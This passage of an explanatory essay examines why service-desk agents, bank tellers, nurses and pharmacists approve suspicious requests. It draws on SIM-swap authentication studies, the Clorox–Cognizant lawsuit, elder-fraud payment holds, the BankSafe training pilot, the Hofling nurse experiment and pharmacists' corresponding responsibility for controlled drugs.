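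The phone study mainly shows that people comply with requests, and it doesn't prove that they approve ones they find suspicious. According to the experimenters' notes, 56 of the 103 students handed over their phones without hesitating and another 15 hesitated but didn't speak. Of the 28 who asked a question, many only wanted to clarify the instructions. Just two expressed unease, scepticism or an objection. The others may have had doubts and kept them to themselves, or may have trusted a university experimenter not to do anything bad.

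A second study came a little closer to measuring how often people act against their own judgement. Of the 105 students who received the request, 91 complied, and 17 of them said afterwards that a reasonable person would not have done so. But thinking a request unreasonable is different from suspecting that the requester has a hidden motive.

In the same study, the experimenter told half of these students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing wouldn't affect their payment. Most who heard this understood it, but 83.0% still handed over their phones, compared with 90.4% of those who didn't hear it. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study doesn't show that the reminder was useless. With so few students, the result is consistent with anything from a slight rise in compliance to a fall of about 20 percentage points.

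Sommers and Bohns suggest that people comply for social reasons rather than because they don't know their rights. Refusing a request can imply that the person asking is untrustworthy or that the request is improper, and people will do a lot to avoid that embarrassment. Deference to the experimenter's authority may also have played a part. They point out that fewer people obeyed Stanley Milgram's instructions to give a stranger electric shocks when the instructions came by telephone rather than in person. This suggests that a caller puts less pressure on an agent than a customer at a counter does.

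A manager who writes the rules for a service desk is in much the same position as the students who only imagined the request. It seems obvious from an office that an agent should refuse a caller who can't prove their identity, and a manager who believes this will see little need to make refusing easier. A line in the manual allowing agents to refuse is probably not enough, although agents, unlike the students, have training and a duty to protect customers.

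### How a failed check turns into an approval

Service agents have to help customers get into their accounts and keep everyone else out. Usually these aims don't conflict, because the caller is the customer. Account recovery is the awkward case, since people call precisely because they have lost the password, phone or card that would normally prove who they are. A bad request can get through in four steps, each of which seems reasonable when it happens:

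1. **The caller fails a check.** The agent asks for a PIN, for example, and the caller doesn't know it.
2. **The caller gives a plausible excuse.** They say they have forgotten it. Honest callers say the same thing, and the agent has no way to disprove it.
3. **The agent offers an easier check.** This feels like helping someone who is stuck. Insisting on the PIN would mean showing that they doubt the excuse.
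4. **The caller passes, and the agent approves the request.** The agent now has a respectable reason to say yes and stops thinking about the PIN.

The agent may have been suspicious at the first step, but the procedure doesn't require them to act on that suspicion, or even to decide whether they believe the caller. If the procedure allows the easier check, they can approve the request and truthfully say they followed the rules.

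### Phone-number transfers at five US carriers

A SIM card connects a phone number to a handset. Someone who persuades a carrier to move a customer's number to a new SIM card will receive that customer's calls and texts, including any login codes. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) tested how well five US carriers protected customers against this.

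The researchers opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten with each carrier, and used them for at least a week to build a history. Between May and July 2019, their research assistants called customer service, said the SIM card seemed faulty, and asked to move the number to a new one. They played an impostor who initially knew only the customer's name and phone number. If they couldn't answer a security question, they claimed to have forgotten the answer or gave a wrong one. They persisted after failing but used no tricks to persuade the agent.

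| Carrier | Attempts | Successful transfers | Checks passed in each successful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | 10 | One |
| T-Mobile | 10 | 10 | One |
| Verizon | 10 | 10 | One |
| Tracfone | 10 | 6 | None |
| US Mobile | 10 | 3 | None |

Thirty-nine of the 50 attempts succeeded. At the three largest carriers, callers got through by passing a single check, even after failing others. In all ten calls to T-Mobile, agents asked first for a PIN, then for a one-time code, and finally for details of recent calls on the account. The callers passed only the last check, which was the weakest.

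That consistency suggests that T-Mobile's agents were following a procedure. If so, their approvals are weak evidence about whether they found it hard to refuse, because their employer had already decided that one correct answer was enough. An agent who felt uneasy about the two failed checks would have had to break the procedure to act on that unease.

Agents at Tracfone and US Mobile approved nine of the 20 requests, even though the callers could not answer any of their questions correctly. Lee and colleagues think that some agents forgot to check the caller's identity, and conclude that the carriers' computer systems let agents make the change without a successful check.

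Some agents gave away part of the answer. One AT&T agent let the caller keep guessing a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer. US Mobile agents disclosed parts of customers' billing or email addresses as hints, and said they could verify the caller once the caller remembered the rest. Giving hints would be kind to a forgetful customer, but it also suggests that these agents saw the check as an obstacle they should help the caller past.

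None of this shows whether the agents were suspicious. The researchers didn't record or transcribe the calls, and they report only what the agents asked and did. The 39 approvals could include some by agents who had doubts and approved anyway, some by agents who believed the story, and some by agents who never considered whether it was true. The callers put very little pressure on the agents, so a service desk can approve most bad requests even when its agents aren't afraid of a confrontation.

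Ten calls per carrier is also a small sample. A carrier that approved only 80% of such requests would still have about an 11% chance of approving ten out of ten. The results apply to prepaid accounts, and the researchers found very tentative signs that some carriers gave better protection to customers with monthly contracts. US Mobile's chief operating officer, quoted in FierceWireless' *Researchers identify 5 prepaid carriers as vulnerable to SIM swap fraud*, said he couldn't comment on the details of the experiments but that security was a top priority for the company.

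The carriers learned of the findings in July 2019. In January 2020, T-Mobile told the researchers that it had stopped using call records to verify customers. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US carriers, began writing new rules in September 2021, and its acting chair cited the study as a reason for them. By mid-November 2023, the commission had adopted rules that require carriers to improve how they verify customers. According to Lee and colleagues, the rules cite their research more than 50 times. Finding out whether agents now refuse more impostors would take another round of test calls.

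The researchers recommended better training but warned that it would not be enough on its own. They wanted carriers to stop using insecure checks and to hide customers' details from agents until the caller has proved their identity, so that helpful agents cannot give hints. They also suggested that a failed check should lead to measures such as a 24-hour delay and a message to the customer.

### The Clorox service desk

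Companies run similar desks for their own employees. Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, had outsourced its desk to the IT company Cognizant for more than a decade when it suffered a damaging cyberattack in August 2023. Clorox later sued, alleging that Cognizant's agents simply gave passwords to intruders who called and asked for them. The calls took place on 11 August, according to court documents described by The Record.

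Clorox says it had given the agents a clear procedure, which Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes. Agents were supposed to direct anyone who needed a new password to an online tool that verified their identity. If the tool was unavailable, agents had to check the employee's username and manager's name before resetting the password, and then send confirmation emails.

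The lawsuit includes three partial transcripts that allegedly show agents resetting passwords without checking who was calling (Carrier Management, 2025). In one, the caller says they can't connect because they don't have a password, and the agent offers to provide one. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it performed them reasonably. The companies therefore disagree partly about whose job it was to protect the network, which corresponds to the third step from a warning sign to a stopped request.

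If the transcripts are accurate, these calls were simpler than the four-step version. The agents didn't make a check, so the callers didn't need an excuse for failing one. The agents may have felt awkward about questioning a locked-out colleague, or they may have been acting out of habit, and the passages quoted in the reports don't show which. Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a law firm's note on the case, lists "ignored red flags" among the alleged failures. That could mean the agents overlooked the warning signs or noticed them and carried on, so the phrase doesn't show whether anyone was suspicious.

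*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but allowed most of Clorox's $380 million lawsuit against Cognizant to continue. The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so the ruling doesn't establish that Clorox's account is true.

### Most callers who fail a check are genuine

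An agent accused of being too trusting could fairly reply that nearly everyone who fails a check is telling the truth, because people often forget their PINs and very few callers are impostors. Some invented but plausible figures illustrate this. Suppose that 1 caller in 1,000 is an impostor, and that 10% of genuine callers and 95% of impostors fail the first check. Suppose also that, among those who fail, 95% of the genuine callers and 60% of the impostors can pass an easier check.

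| Per 100,000 callers | Genuine | Impostors | Share who are impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All callers | 99,900 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Pass the first check | 89,910 | 5 | 0.006% |
| Fail the first check | 9,990 | 95 | 0.94% |
| Fail it, then pass the easier check | 9,490 | 57 | 0.60% |

More than 99% of the callers who fail the first check are genuine. An agent who accused them all of fraud would almost always be wrong and would probably not keep the job for long, particularly if the company scores agents on customer satisfaction.

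Passing the easier check lowers the chance that a caller is an impostor only from 0.94% to 0.60%, which is still about 100 times the figure for callers who passed the first check. An agent who treats both groups as equally safe ignores most of the information from the first check. The easier check also raises the number of impostors who get in from 5 to 62.

Whether 0.60% is too high depends on the costs. In the earlier example, the organisation's refusal threshold was 0.25% and the reviewer's was 9.1%. With those thresholds, the organisation would want its agents to refuse these callers, and the agents would want to approve them.

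In these figures, the easier check also gets 9,490 genuine customers back into their accounts, or about 166 for every extra impostor it lets in. All of those customers would be locked out if the check were abolished. Lee and colleagues note that carriers often market prepaid plans to people on low incomes, who are therefore more exposed to weak checks. The same people would suffer if stricter checks left them without a working phone.

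A company can avoid much of this harm with a hold, in which the agent accepts the easier check but delays the change for a day, and the company sends a message to the contact details it already has. Suppose that this always exposes an impostor, and that each impostor who gets in does $20,000 of damage. Delaying everyone who failed the first check and passed the second is then worthwhile if a day's wait costs a genuine customer less than about $120 on average, as it probably does for most people. The harm could be far greater for someone waiting for a call from a hospital, so the company would need some way to make exceptions, and impostors would try to use it.

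An agent's justification for approving a suspicious caller is weaker when the same account has a history of failed checks. An impostor can hang up and try again with a different agent. Three of the ten attempts at US Mobile succeeded. If each call had an independent 30% chance of success, an impostor who made five calls would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. An agent has no reason to be especially suspicious of the fifth call unless they can see that four others failed that morning.

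A caller who fails several security checks isn't always a fraudster. Someone whose bag has been stolen may have lost their phone, their bank card and the notebook with their PIN in it, and so fail several checks for one innocent reason. The agent can't distinguish this caller from an impostor by how upset they sound, and more questions that depend on the stolen items won't help. A check that doesn't depend on those items, such as a visit to a shop with identification, would give the agent an alternative to approving the request or accusing the caller.

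A phone agent's doubts usually end once they know who is calling. A bank teller may still have doubts after identifying a customer, because the customer is often who they claim to be and is asking for their own money.

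## Bank tellers and the customer's right to the money

Checking identity doesn't stop a fraudster who has persuaded the real account holder to make the withdrawal. The customer may believe they are avoiding arrest or making a good investment, and the fraudster has often coached them on how to answer the bank's questions. The customer also has a right to the money, so a teller who refuses has to overrule the person they are trying to protect.

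American Banker's *Banks urged to 'shift left' to fight elder fraud* reports on a 2026 security conference talk by Rick Swenson, who runs fraud management at TIAA, an American retirement services company. Swenson said that detecting a scam is quite different from preventing a loss. He described an 87-year-old widow who tried to move $250,000 out of her retirement account for what she thought was a genuine investment. TIAA suspended the transfer, which upset her. Its staff needed three and a half weeks, and help from the local sheriff, the FBI and Adult Protective Services (the agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults), to convince her to cancel it. TIAA suspected fraud from the start, so better detection would have made little difference.

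### A cash withdrawal, step by step

AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, describes a woman in her sixties who went into a Fifth Third bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. In fact, callers posing as a sheriff, a police captain and a judge had told her that she would be arrested for missing jury duty unless she paid a bond through a cryptocurrency machine. A withdrawal like this can go through five stages:

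1. **Warning signs.** The woman was visibly shaken and in a hurry, and she turned down a cashier's check and a wire transfer. Staff sometimes see nothing wrong at this point. KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors* mentions an older customer in Rhode Island who withdrew $9,000 for a kitchen renovation without raising any concern. The money went to a scammer.
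2. **Questions.** The teller asks what the money is for. A suspicious teller with a long queue may ask only once, and one who fears giving offence may ask in a way that invites an easy answer.
3. **Cover story.** The customer gives the answer the fraudster supplied. The teller can't show that there is no boat, and some people do pay cash for boats. If the teller wants to avoid an argument, the story gives them a reason to stop asking.
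4. **Written warning.** Suppose the bank's procedure is to hand over a page about scams and ask the customer to sign it. A fraudster who expects this can tell the customer to sign. The teller may then feel that the customer has taken responsibility, although the signature is no evidence that the story is true.
5. **Payout.** The teller hands over the cash, which the bank has almost no chance of getting back.

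In Columbus, the branch manager, India Pitts, took the customer into a private office and talked to her for about 20 minutes. The woman couldn't give any details about the boat in her cover story. Once the real story started to come out, Pitts asked why the police would want her to put cash into a machine, and put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police. She also asked the woman to fetch her phone from the car, where the fraudster had been waiting on the line for 40 minutes. Even then, the woman wasn't completely sure it was a scam until she visited the police station.

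Pitts noticed the signs, but she could also leave the counter, use a private room and take as long as she needed. An equally suspicious teller who could do none of those things might well have handed over the money. AARP tells the story to promote its training for bank staff, so it shows how an intervention can work, but not how often one succeeds.

Another teller in Rhode Island stopped a withdrawal with much less effort. A 76-year-old woman, on the orders of a man posing as an investigator, asked for $70,000 in cash. The teller replied, "We don't give out that much in cash," while quietly messaging the branch manager, who had known the customer for years. The man had first told her to move about $250,000 out of her investment account, supposedly to buy real estate. Her adviser there said the firm couldn't approve the transaction without more information about the property. Both refused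 without implying she was lying, because each gave a reason that would apply to any customer.

Coaching can leave a warning sign. According to Swenson, coached customers tend to sound flat and scripted, whereas someone withdrawing money for a retirement home in Florida, for example, would normally sound excited. TIAA uses an AI system to look for such patterns in phone transcripts. Some honest people also sound flat on the phone, and even when the system is right, somebody still has to change the customer's mind.

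### What bank staff say holds them back

In *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*, Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2019) surveyed 898 staff in five Irish banks and found that 66.5% had at some time suspected that a customer was being financially abused. The figure doesn't measure what staff did about their suspicions.

Gilhooly, Cairns and colleagues (2013), in *Framing the detection of elder financial abuse as professional bystander intervention*, adapted the five-step bystander model to professionals and interviewed 20 bank staff and 20 health staff in England and Scotland. All of them had come across at least one suspected case of elder financial abuse, and neither group had a legal duty to report such cases. Participants described their most recent real cases from the first suspicion until they thought the matter was settled.

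Of the 77 cases described, 35 came from bank staff. In 11 of these, the concern was a suspicious third party, typically someone trying to take control of an older customer's account. Ten involved large cash withdrawals, nine involved oddities in accounts or bills, and three were scams. In the other two, the family seemed more interested in protecting an inheritance than in the customer's care.

Health staff noticed other signs, such as theft from the home or a well-off patient living without basic necessities. The patient's mental capacity mattered in 25 of their 42 cases, but bank staff rarely mentioned it. The cases all involved a mismatch between what staff expected and what they found. A teller may see a customer's unusual withdrawal and a nurse may see the same person's empty kitchen, without either knowing what the other saw.

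Gilhooly and colleagues also counted the barriers to acting that participants mentioned:

| Barrier | Bank staff | Health staff |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and legislation | 40 | 8 |
| Work environment | 14 | 4 |
| Involvement of a family member | 11 | 14 |
| Lack of experience | 7 | 6 |
| Identifying the abuse | 6 | 14 |

Only 6 of the 78 barriers in the bank column concern recognising the abuse. Gilhooly and colleagues interviewed only people who had suspected abuse, so this low count can't show how often bank staff fail to notice it. The table is better evidence of what keeps people from acting once they are suspicious.

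For bank staff, that was mostly uncertainty about the rules. Participants said the Data Protection Act prevented them from reporting, but they generally couldn't say which part. They had some reason to be nervous. Gilhooly and colleagues explain that when a customer wouldn't admit to being a victim, the bank could only file a suspicious activity report with the national crime agency of the time. Contacting anyone else first, including the customer, was an offence. A cashier who half remembers a rule like that could easily decide it's safest to say nothing.

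Other barriers were practical. One cashier wanted to take a customer into an interview room, "but there's no way I can leave the counter". A bank manager described a different problem: it can be hard to tell whether a relative is helping an older person move money or taking it for themselves.

Gilhooly and colleagues also point out that two or more people often have to go through all five steps before anything happens. Suppose a teller escalates 60% of the bad withdrawals they suspect, and the manager stops 60% of those. The branch then stops only 36% of the bad withdrawals the teller suspected. If the teller could place a hold alone, the branch would stop at least the 60% the teller escalates, but it would probably also delay more honest customers.

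### The BankSafe pilot

AARP's training course, BankSafe, is meant to teach people both to notice exploitation and to act on it. The online course takes about an hour. Trainees play a bank teller who meets an older customer in trouble, pick out the warning signs and choose what to do. Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* describes the course's focus as prevention, "as opposed to simply recognizing and reporting exploitation".

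AARP piloted the course for six months with 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions in 11 states. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared employees who had taken the course with those who hadn't. The main results appear in AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training*. The numbers of employees in the table below are estimates, calculated by dividing total savings by savings per employee.

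| | Took BankSafe | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Employees (estimated) | 1,040 | 780 |
| Money stopped from leaving accounts | $900,915 | $54,384 |
| Money stopped per employee | $865 | $70 |
| Improvement in test scores | 133% | 33% |

AARP's press release also reports that the trained group saved 16 times as much in total, partly because that group was larger. The 12-fold difference per employee is therefore the fairer comparison.

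It is harder to say how much of the difference the course caused. AARP and Virginia Tech mention a control group in their summaries but don't explain how employees ended up in it. If keen branches volunteered for the training, or managers picked their best tellers, the trained group may already have been better at stopping fraud. Random assignment would mostly solve this. But if the researchers assigned whole institutions at random, the pilot would in effect compare 82 institutions rather than 1,816 individuals, and a few unusual institutions could sway the result.

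The people who ran the course also helped to evaluate it. Jilenne Gunther, AARP's director of BankSafe, co-wrote the report with Pamela Teaster, director of the Virginia Tech centre. The report used data analysis by Teaster's colleague Tina Savla, according to Adkins (2020), in *Tough on Crime*. The university's involvement is reassuring, but AARP had an interest in a good result.

The savings figure counts money that employees stopped from leaving customers' accounts. Unless somebody confirmed that each case was exploitation, it could include false alarms, such as a gift that a customer wanted to make. It could also include money that the customer withdrew a week later from another bank. A course that encourages staff to step in will probably produce more of both, which would inflate the trained group's figure.

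A single case may account for much of the trained group's total savings. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists among the results one customer who avoided losing $500,000. If that sum is part of the $900,915, it makes up more than half. Without it, the trained group saved about $385 per employee, 5.5 times the comparison group's figure instead of 12 times. The comparison group's total is so small that one more case like the $15,000 withdrawal in Columbus would have raised it by more than a quarter. The course may well have helped, but the pilot provides only a poor estimate of how much.

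AARP has since estimated that organisations using BankSafe have saved $400 million. According to a footnote on AARP's website, the estimate combines self-reported data with the average losses prevented in the original study, so it isn't independent evidence for that study.

### Noticing or acting?

The higher test scores suggest that trained staff knew more about exploitation, which should help them notice it. Virginia Tech also found that trained staff reported suspected exploitation at more than four times the rate of the comparison group. The reporting rate doesn't show whether the course made tellers suspect more cases or made them more willing to report the cases they already suspected.

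Money saved per employee is the number of cases each employee reports multiplied by the money saved per reported case. If trained staff reported four times as many cases and saved 12 times as much money, they saved about three times as much per case, which might mean they were better at stopping the payments they suspected. But without the $500,000 customer, they saved only about 1.4 times as much per case, and nearly all the remaining gain would come from reporting more cases.

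The best evidence that the training changed what employees did is AARP's statement that trained employees were more likely to ask questions when they spotted warning signs. Their reported confidence also rose four times as much as the comparison group's. The report, quoted in AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds*, concludes that the course increases how often staff recognise exploitation, act to prevent it and report it. That is plausible, since the course teaches all three. To measure recognition and action separately, researchers could send actors with the same cover story to trained and untrained branches, then compare how many tellers became suspicious and how many of those still paid out the money.

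The pilot's results may also apply poorly to scams by strangers. Most of the course covers perpetrators the victim knows, and a family member was responsible in 70% of the cases where staff saved money. Stopping a grandson who is pressuring his grandmother at the counter is a different task from persuading a customer that the sheriff on the phone is an impostor.

### The duty to pay

Training can't give a bank the legal right to keep a customer waiting. In the leading UK case, a fraudster persuaded Mrs Philipp to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. A police officer had visited her and her husband at home and warned them about the fraud, according to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), but she still went into a Barclays branch and authorised the payments. She later sued the bank, arguing that it should have enquired further before paying because of the size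 and destination of the payments.

In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mrs Philipp's main claim. DLA Piper (2023) summarises the ruling as requiring a bank to promptly carry out a payment that its customer has authorised, whether or not the payment is wise. Daiwa lost the Singularis case because the man giving the instructions was stealing from the company that owned the account, which an agent has no authority to do. Mrs Philipp, by contrast, was giving instructions about her own money. Maitland Chambers notes that the court left questions of social policy to legislators.

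The ruling meant that a bank faced little legal risk from approving a payment like Mrs Philipp's, while stopping a valid payment could breach its duty to the customer. A bank that considered only its legal position would therefore need to be very sure of fraud before it stopped a payment. Legislators and regulators have since changed the consequences for banks of both approving and stopping many payments within the UK.

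Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days from receiving the order. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) sets out the conditions. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer by the end of the business day after receiving the order. It may wait only as long as it needs to decide whether to pay. It must tell the customer about the delay and is liable to them for the consequences. According to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, the minister responsible said the extra time would help to "break the fraudster's spell".

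The power covers only sterling payments within the UK, so it would not have applied to Mrs Philipp's transfers to the United Arab Emirates. It is also little use to a teller facing a request for cash. The regulations concern delays in crediting another account, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, and a cash withdrawal does not credit one.

According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's guidance *FG24/6*, the regulations also supported a rule that came into force on 7 October 2024, requiring banks to reimburse victims tricked into sending a payment. Approving a fraudulent transfer therefore costs the bank more, and delaying one has become legally safer. Both changes should lead banks to refuse payments on weaker suspicion. There is little public evidence on how often banks have used the power to delay payments or how much fraud it has prevented.

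### American hold laws

The United States has gone further on holds, mostly through state laws, which a bank usually needs before it can hold a customer's money. The federal Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects banks and their staff from liability when they report suspected exploitation to the authorities in good faith, provided the staff have had training, but it doesn't let the bank hold the money in the meantime.

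By January 2025 about half the states had laws that let banks hold or refuse suspicious transactions by older or vulnerable customers, according to the ABA Foundation's *State 'Hold' Laws and Elder Financial Exploitation Prevention*. Nevada's law lets a bank delay a payment to a depositor over 60 by up to 15 business days, even against the depositor's will (Rininger, 2023). Idaho followed in July 2025 with holds of up to 15 days for customers who are 65 or older or have a disability (Beamish, 2025). California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024. A risk officer at a Californian bank told the ABA Foundation that if she froze funds over suspected fraud, the bank could be liable for wrongly refusing to honour the customer's checks.

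The ABA Foundation, which is linked to the American banking industry's trade association, surveyed 158 banks in the autumn of 2024. Among those in states with hold laws, only half said they had used one. The 42 banks that had done so answered further questions:

| Banks that had used a hold law | Share |
|---|---|
| Found it useful in preventing exploitation | 42.9% |
| Thought it was too early to tell | 33.3% |
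| Wanted to be able to hold transactions for longer | 52.4% |
| Reported negative reactions from customers | 45.2% |
| Reported that a customer had closed their account | 16.7% |

These are the opinions of banks, which have an interest in legal protection, not a count of frauds prevented. But the survey helps explain why a power to hold isn't enough on its own. Around 40% of the banks in states with hold laws doubted, or were unsure, that the law protected them enough from lawsuits. About 78% trained branch staff on the law, so at roughly one bank in five, a suspicious teller might not know that a hold was possible.

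The time limits can also be too short for the most committed victims. TIAA took three and a half weeks to persuade its 87-year-old customer, far longer than the UK's limit of four business days and slightly longer than Nevada's 15 business days. Some states allow extensions. Without one, a bank that uses the hold as legislators intended may still have to release the money to a customer who remains deceived and is now also angry.

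Researchers have only begun to measure how well temporary holds work. DeLiema and Kolluri (2025), in *New Interventions for Older Adult Victim-Survivors of Financial Fraud*, write that there is very little research on what protects older adults from fraud, and list a study of holds among the work in progress. A useful study would follow customers for several months after a hold, since some will send the money anyway.

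### The case for letting the customer decide

Until recently, many American banks would have said that none of this was their business. Teaster told KFF Health News that their attitude was "an adult has the capacity to make poor choices", and the bank would let them make those choices. There are good reasons for that view. People are entitled to lend money to an unreliable son or put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and a teller has no special insight into whether they will regret it. Laws that apply from the age of 60 or 65 also allow banks to delay paying a competent customer when they would have to pay a younger one.

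A hold is easiest to defend when someone has deceived the customer. The woman in Columbus wanted to avoid arrest, and feeding $15,000 into a machine would not have helped, so the hold served her own aims. The UK regulations follow this reasoning. They require grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer is being dishonest, so a bank can't hold a payment just because it is unwise.

But staff can't always tell deception from generosity. One manager in the study by Gilhooly and colleagues described a man who knew a woman was taking his money but kept letting her back in. The man considered her a friend and refused to pursue the matter with the police. The professionals involved decided he had the mental capacity to make that choice, so they couldn't override him.

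Holds can also harm the people they protect. Gao, DeLiema and Bindra (2026), in *Financial Protection Versus Self-Determination, Perspectives from Fraud Victims*, analysed 12 interviews with victims of financial exploitation or their representatives. The victims' average age was 75 and their average loss was $52,690. Most understood that a hold was meant to protect them, but some felt it infringed their financial autonomy. Many were confused about its purpose or how long it would last, and others had trouble paying their bills. Criminals had exploited these victims, so an honest customer whose bank was mistaken would have a stronger complaint.

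The threshold formula can take account of both the harm and the chance that a hold fails. Let D be the cost of the delay to an honest customer, L the amount a victim would lose, and q the chance that the hold saves a victim's money. Ignoring other costs, the bank should place the hold when p × q × L is larger than (1 − p) × D, which gives:

**hold when p > D / (D + qL)**

If half of all victims change their minds during a hold, and waiting costs an honest customer $100 in inconvenience, then holding a $15,000 withdrawal is worthwhile once the probability of fraud is above 1.3%. If only one victim in ten changes their mind, the threshold rises to about 6%. If half do, but the delay would make an honest customer lose a $5,000 deposit on a house, it rises to 40%. A teller should therefore ask what the money is for, when the customer needs it, and what would happen if it came late. Fraudsters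 will coach their victims on the questions about timing too, but the bank can sometimes check the answers, for instance by calling the solicitor handling the house purchase.

A bank can also make the delay less harmful to the customer. Gao and colleagues recommend letting customers keep access to some of their money during a hold and clearly explaining what is happening. A customer who can still pay the rent has much less to lose from a mistaken hold, so the bank can justify placing one on weaker evidence.

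Customers can name a trusted contact in advance, a person the bank may call if it suspects exploitation. The contact gets no access to the account, and the customer makes the choice when no fraudster is on the phone. Nearly half of the banks that had used a hold law told the ABA Foundation that they notify such contacts. Calling someone the customer chose respects the customer's wishes better than letting a stranger at the counter decide. But if family members are responsible for most of the exploitation that tellers stop, as the BankSafe results suggest, the trusted contact will sometimes be the one taking the money.

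## Pharmacists and the prescription someone else has signed

When a pharmacist sees a prescription, a doctor has already chosen the drug and signed for it. The signature is some evidence that the request is sound, so a pharmacist can reasonably worry less about it. But it can also lead them to skip checks or assume that an odd prescription must have a good reason behind it. The best-known experiments on this involved nurses, who face the same problem when a doctor orders a drug for one of their patients.

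### The doctor on the telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a study, published in 1966, in which Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. The caller said he was Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of the nurses had met. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten and give a patient 20 mg, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Astroten was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient took it.

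Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the drug, even though hospital rules didn't allow telephone orders, the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and the nurses had no way to confirm who was calling. Only one asked the caller who he was and why he was on the ward.

The researchers interviewed the nurses within about half an hour. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. They saw the warning sign but didn't read it as a possible mistake, so they failed at the second step toward stopping a request. By their own account, few of the nurses approved an order they found suspicious. Some may have had doubts they didn't want to admit, since the nurses also said that doctors became seriously annoyed when nurses refused telephone orders.

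Another 33 nurses and student nurses read a description of the call, and 31 said they would refuse. Most were students, and they worked at a different hospital, so the comparison is rough. But it fits the finding that people who only imagine a request underestimate how likely they are to comply.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson published a similar experiment with a very different result:

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
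|---|---|---|
| Nurses telephoned | 22 | 18 |
| Name the caller gave | A doctor they had never met | A real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which didn't exist | Valium, which they knew |
| Colleagues to consult | Nobody available | Free to consult |
| Went to give the overdose | 21 | 2 |

Three things changed at once, so we can't tell which caused the difference. The doctor's familiar name probably didn't, because it gave the nurses less reason to doubt the caller. Knowing the drug is a more likely explanation, since a nurse who knows what too much Valium does can judge the dose herself. If she has never heard of Astroten, she has only the label and the doctor's word.

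Having colleagues nearby doesn't always help. Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues, in which a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order to 48 teams during a simulated emergency with a child. Half the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when their members challenged each other poorly and when the doctor behaved more hierarchically.

### How much a signature is worth

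Suppose 1 order in 100 is wrong when the doctor first thinks of it, and the doctor catches nine out of ten of these mistakes before signing. Only about 1 signed order in 1,000 is then wrong. If a warning sign is 16 times as common in wrong orders as in correct ones, as in the earlier example, seeing it raises the chance that the order is wrong to about 1.6%. If the doctor had signed without checking, that chance would be about 14%.

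A pharmacist who trusts the signature is therefore right to worry less, provided the doctor checked the prescription. If the doctor was careless, or is the source of the problem, the pharmacist will think the risk is about a ninth of what it is.

Trust can also undo the benefit of having two checks. Suppose the doctor catches 90% of bad orders and the pharmacist catches 80% of the rest. Out of 100 bad orders, only two get through. If the pharmacist relies on the doctor and catches only 20% of the rest, eight get through. If the doctor also relaxes because a pharmacist will check the order later, and catches only 60%, 32 get through, compared with ten for a careful doctor working alone.

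### Corresponding responsibility

American law deals with this problem by making the pharmacist responsible as well as the doctor. It applies to controlled drugs, which the government regulates closely because people can misuse them or become dependent on them. They include opioid painkillers such as oxycodone and morphine. A doctor may prescribe these drugs only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. The pharmacist has a "corresponding responsibility" to determine independently that the doctor has done so.

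The Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024), part of its lawsuit against the pharmacy chain CVS, lists three duties for pharmacists: identify any warning signs, resolve them, and document the reason for filling the prescription. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription breaks the law, and deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing.

Common warning signs include:

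- a very high dose, or an opioid together with a sedative and a muscle relaxant
- prescriptions from several doctors, or visits to several pharmacies
- requests for a refill before the last supply should have run out
- payment in cash by someone who has insurance
- a long journey between the patient, the doctor and the pharmacy
- a doctor who keeps prescribing the same drug at the same dose

A pharmacist who doubts a prescription can look at the patient's records, call the doctor, and check the state's monitoring database, which lists the controlled drugs a patient has obtained, including from other pharmacies. If these checks resolve the doubt, the pharmacist fills the prescription and writes down why. CVS trained its pharmacists to refuse the prescription if the doubt remained.

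The checks answer different questions:

| What may be wrong | Calling the doctor | Checking the database |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forged the prescription | Usually exposes it | Rarely helps |
| The patient is visiting several doctors | Helps only if the doctor knows | Usually shows it |
| The doctor is selling prescriptions | The doctor will probably confirm it | Shows this patient's drugs, but not the doctor's other patients |

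### When the doctor confirms the prescription

Suppose a pharmacist has doubts about 100 prescriptions. Eighty are genuine, ten are forgeries, and ten come from doctors who sell prescriptions. The pharmacist calls every doctor. The calls expose the ten forgeries, and the doctors confirm the other 90. Ten of those 90 are still bad, so a confirmed prescription has an 11% chance of being bad, down from 20% before the calls.

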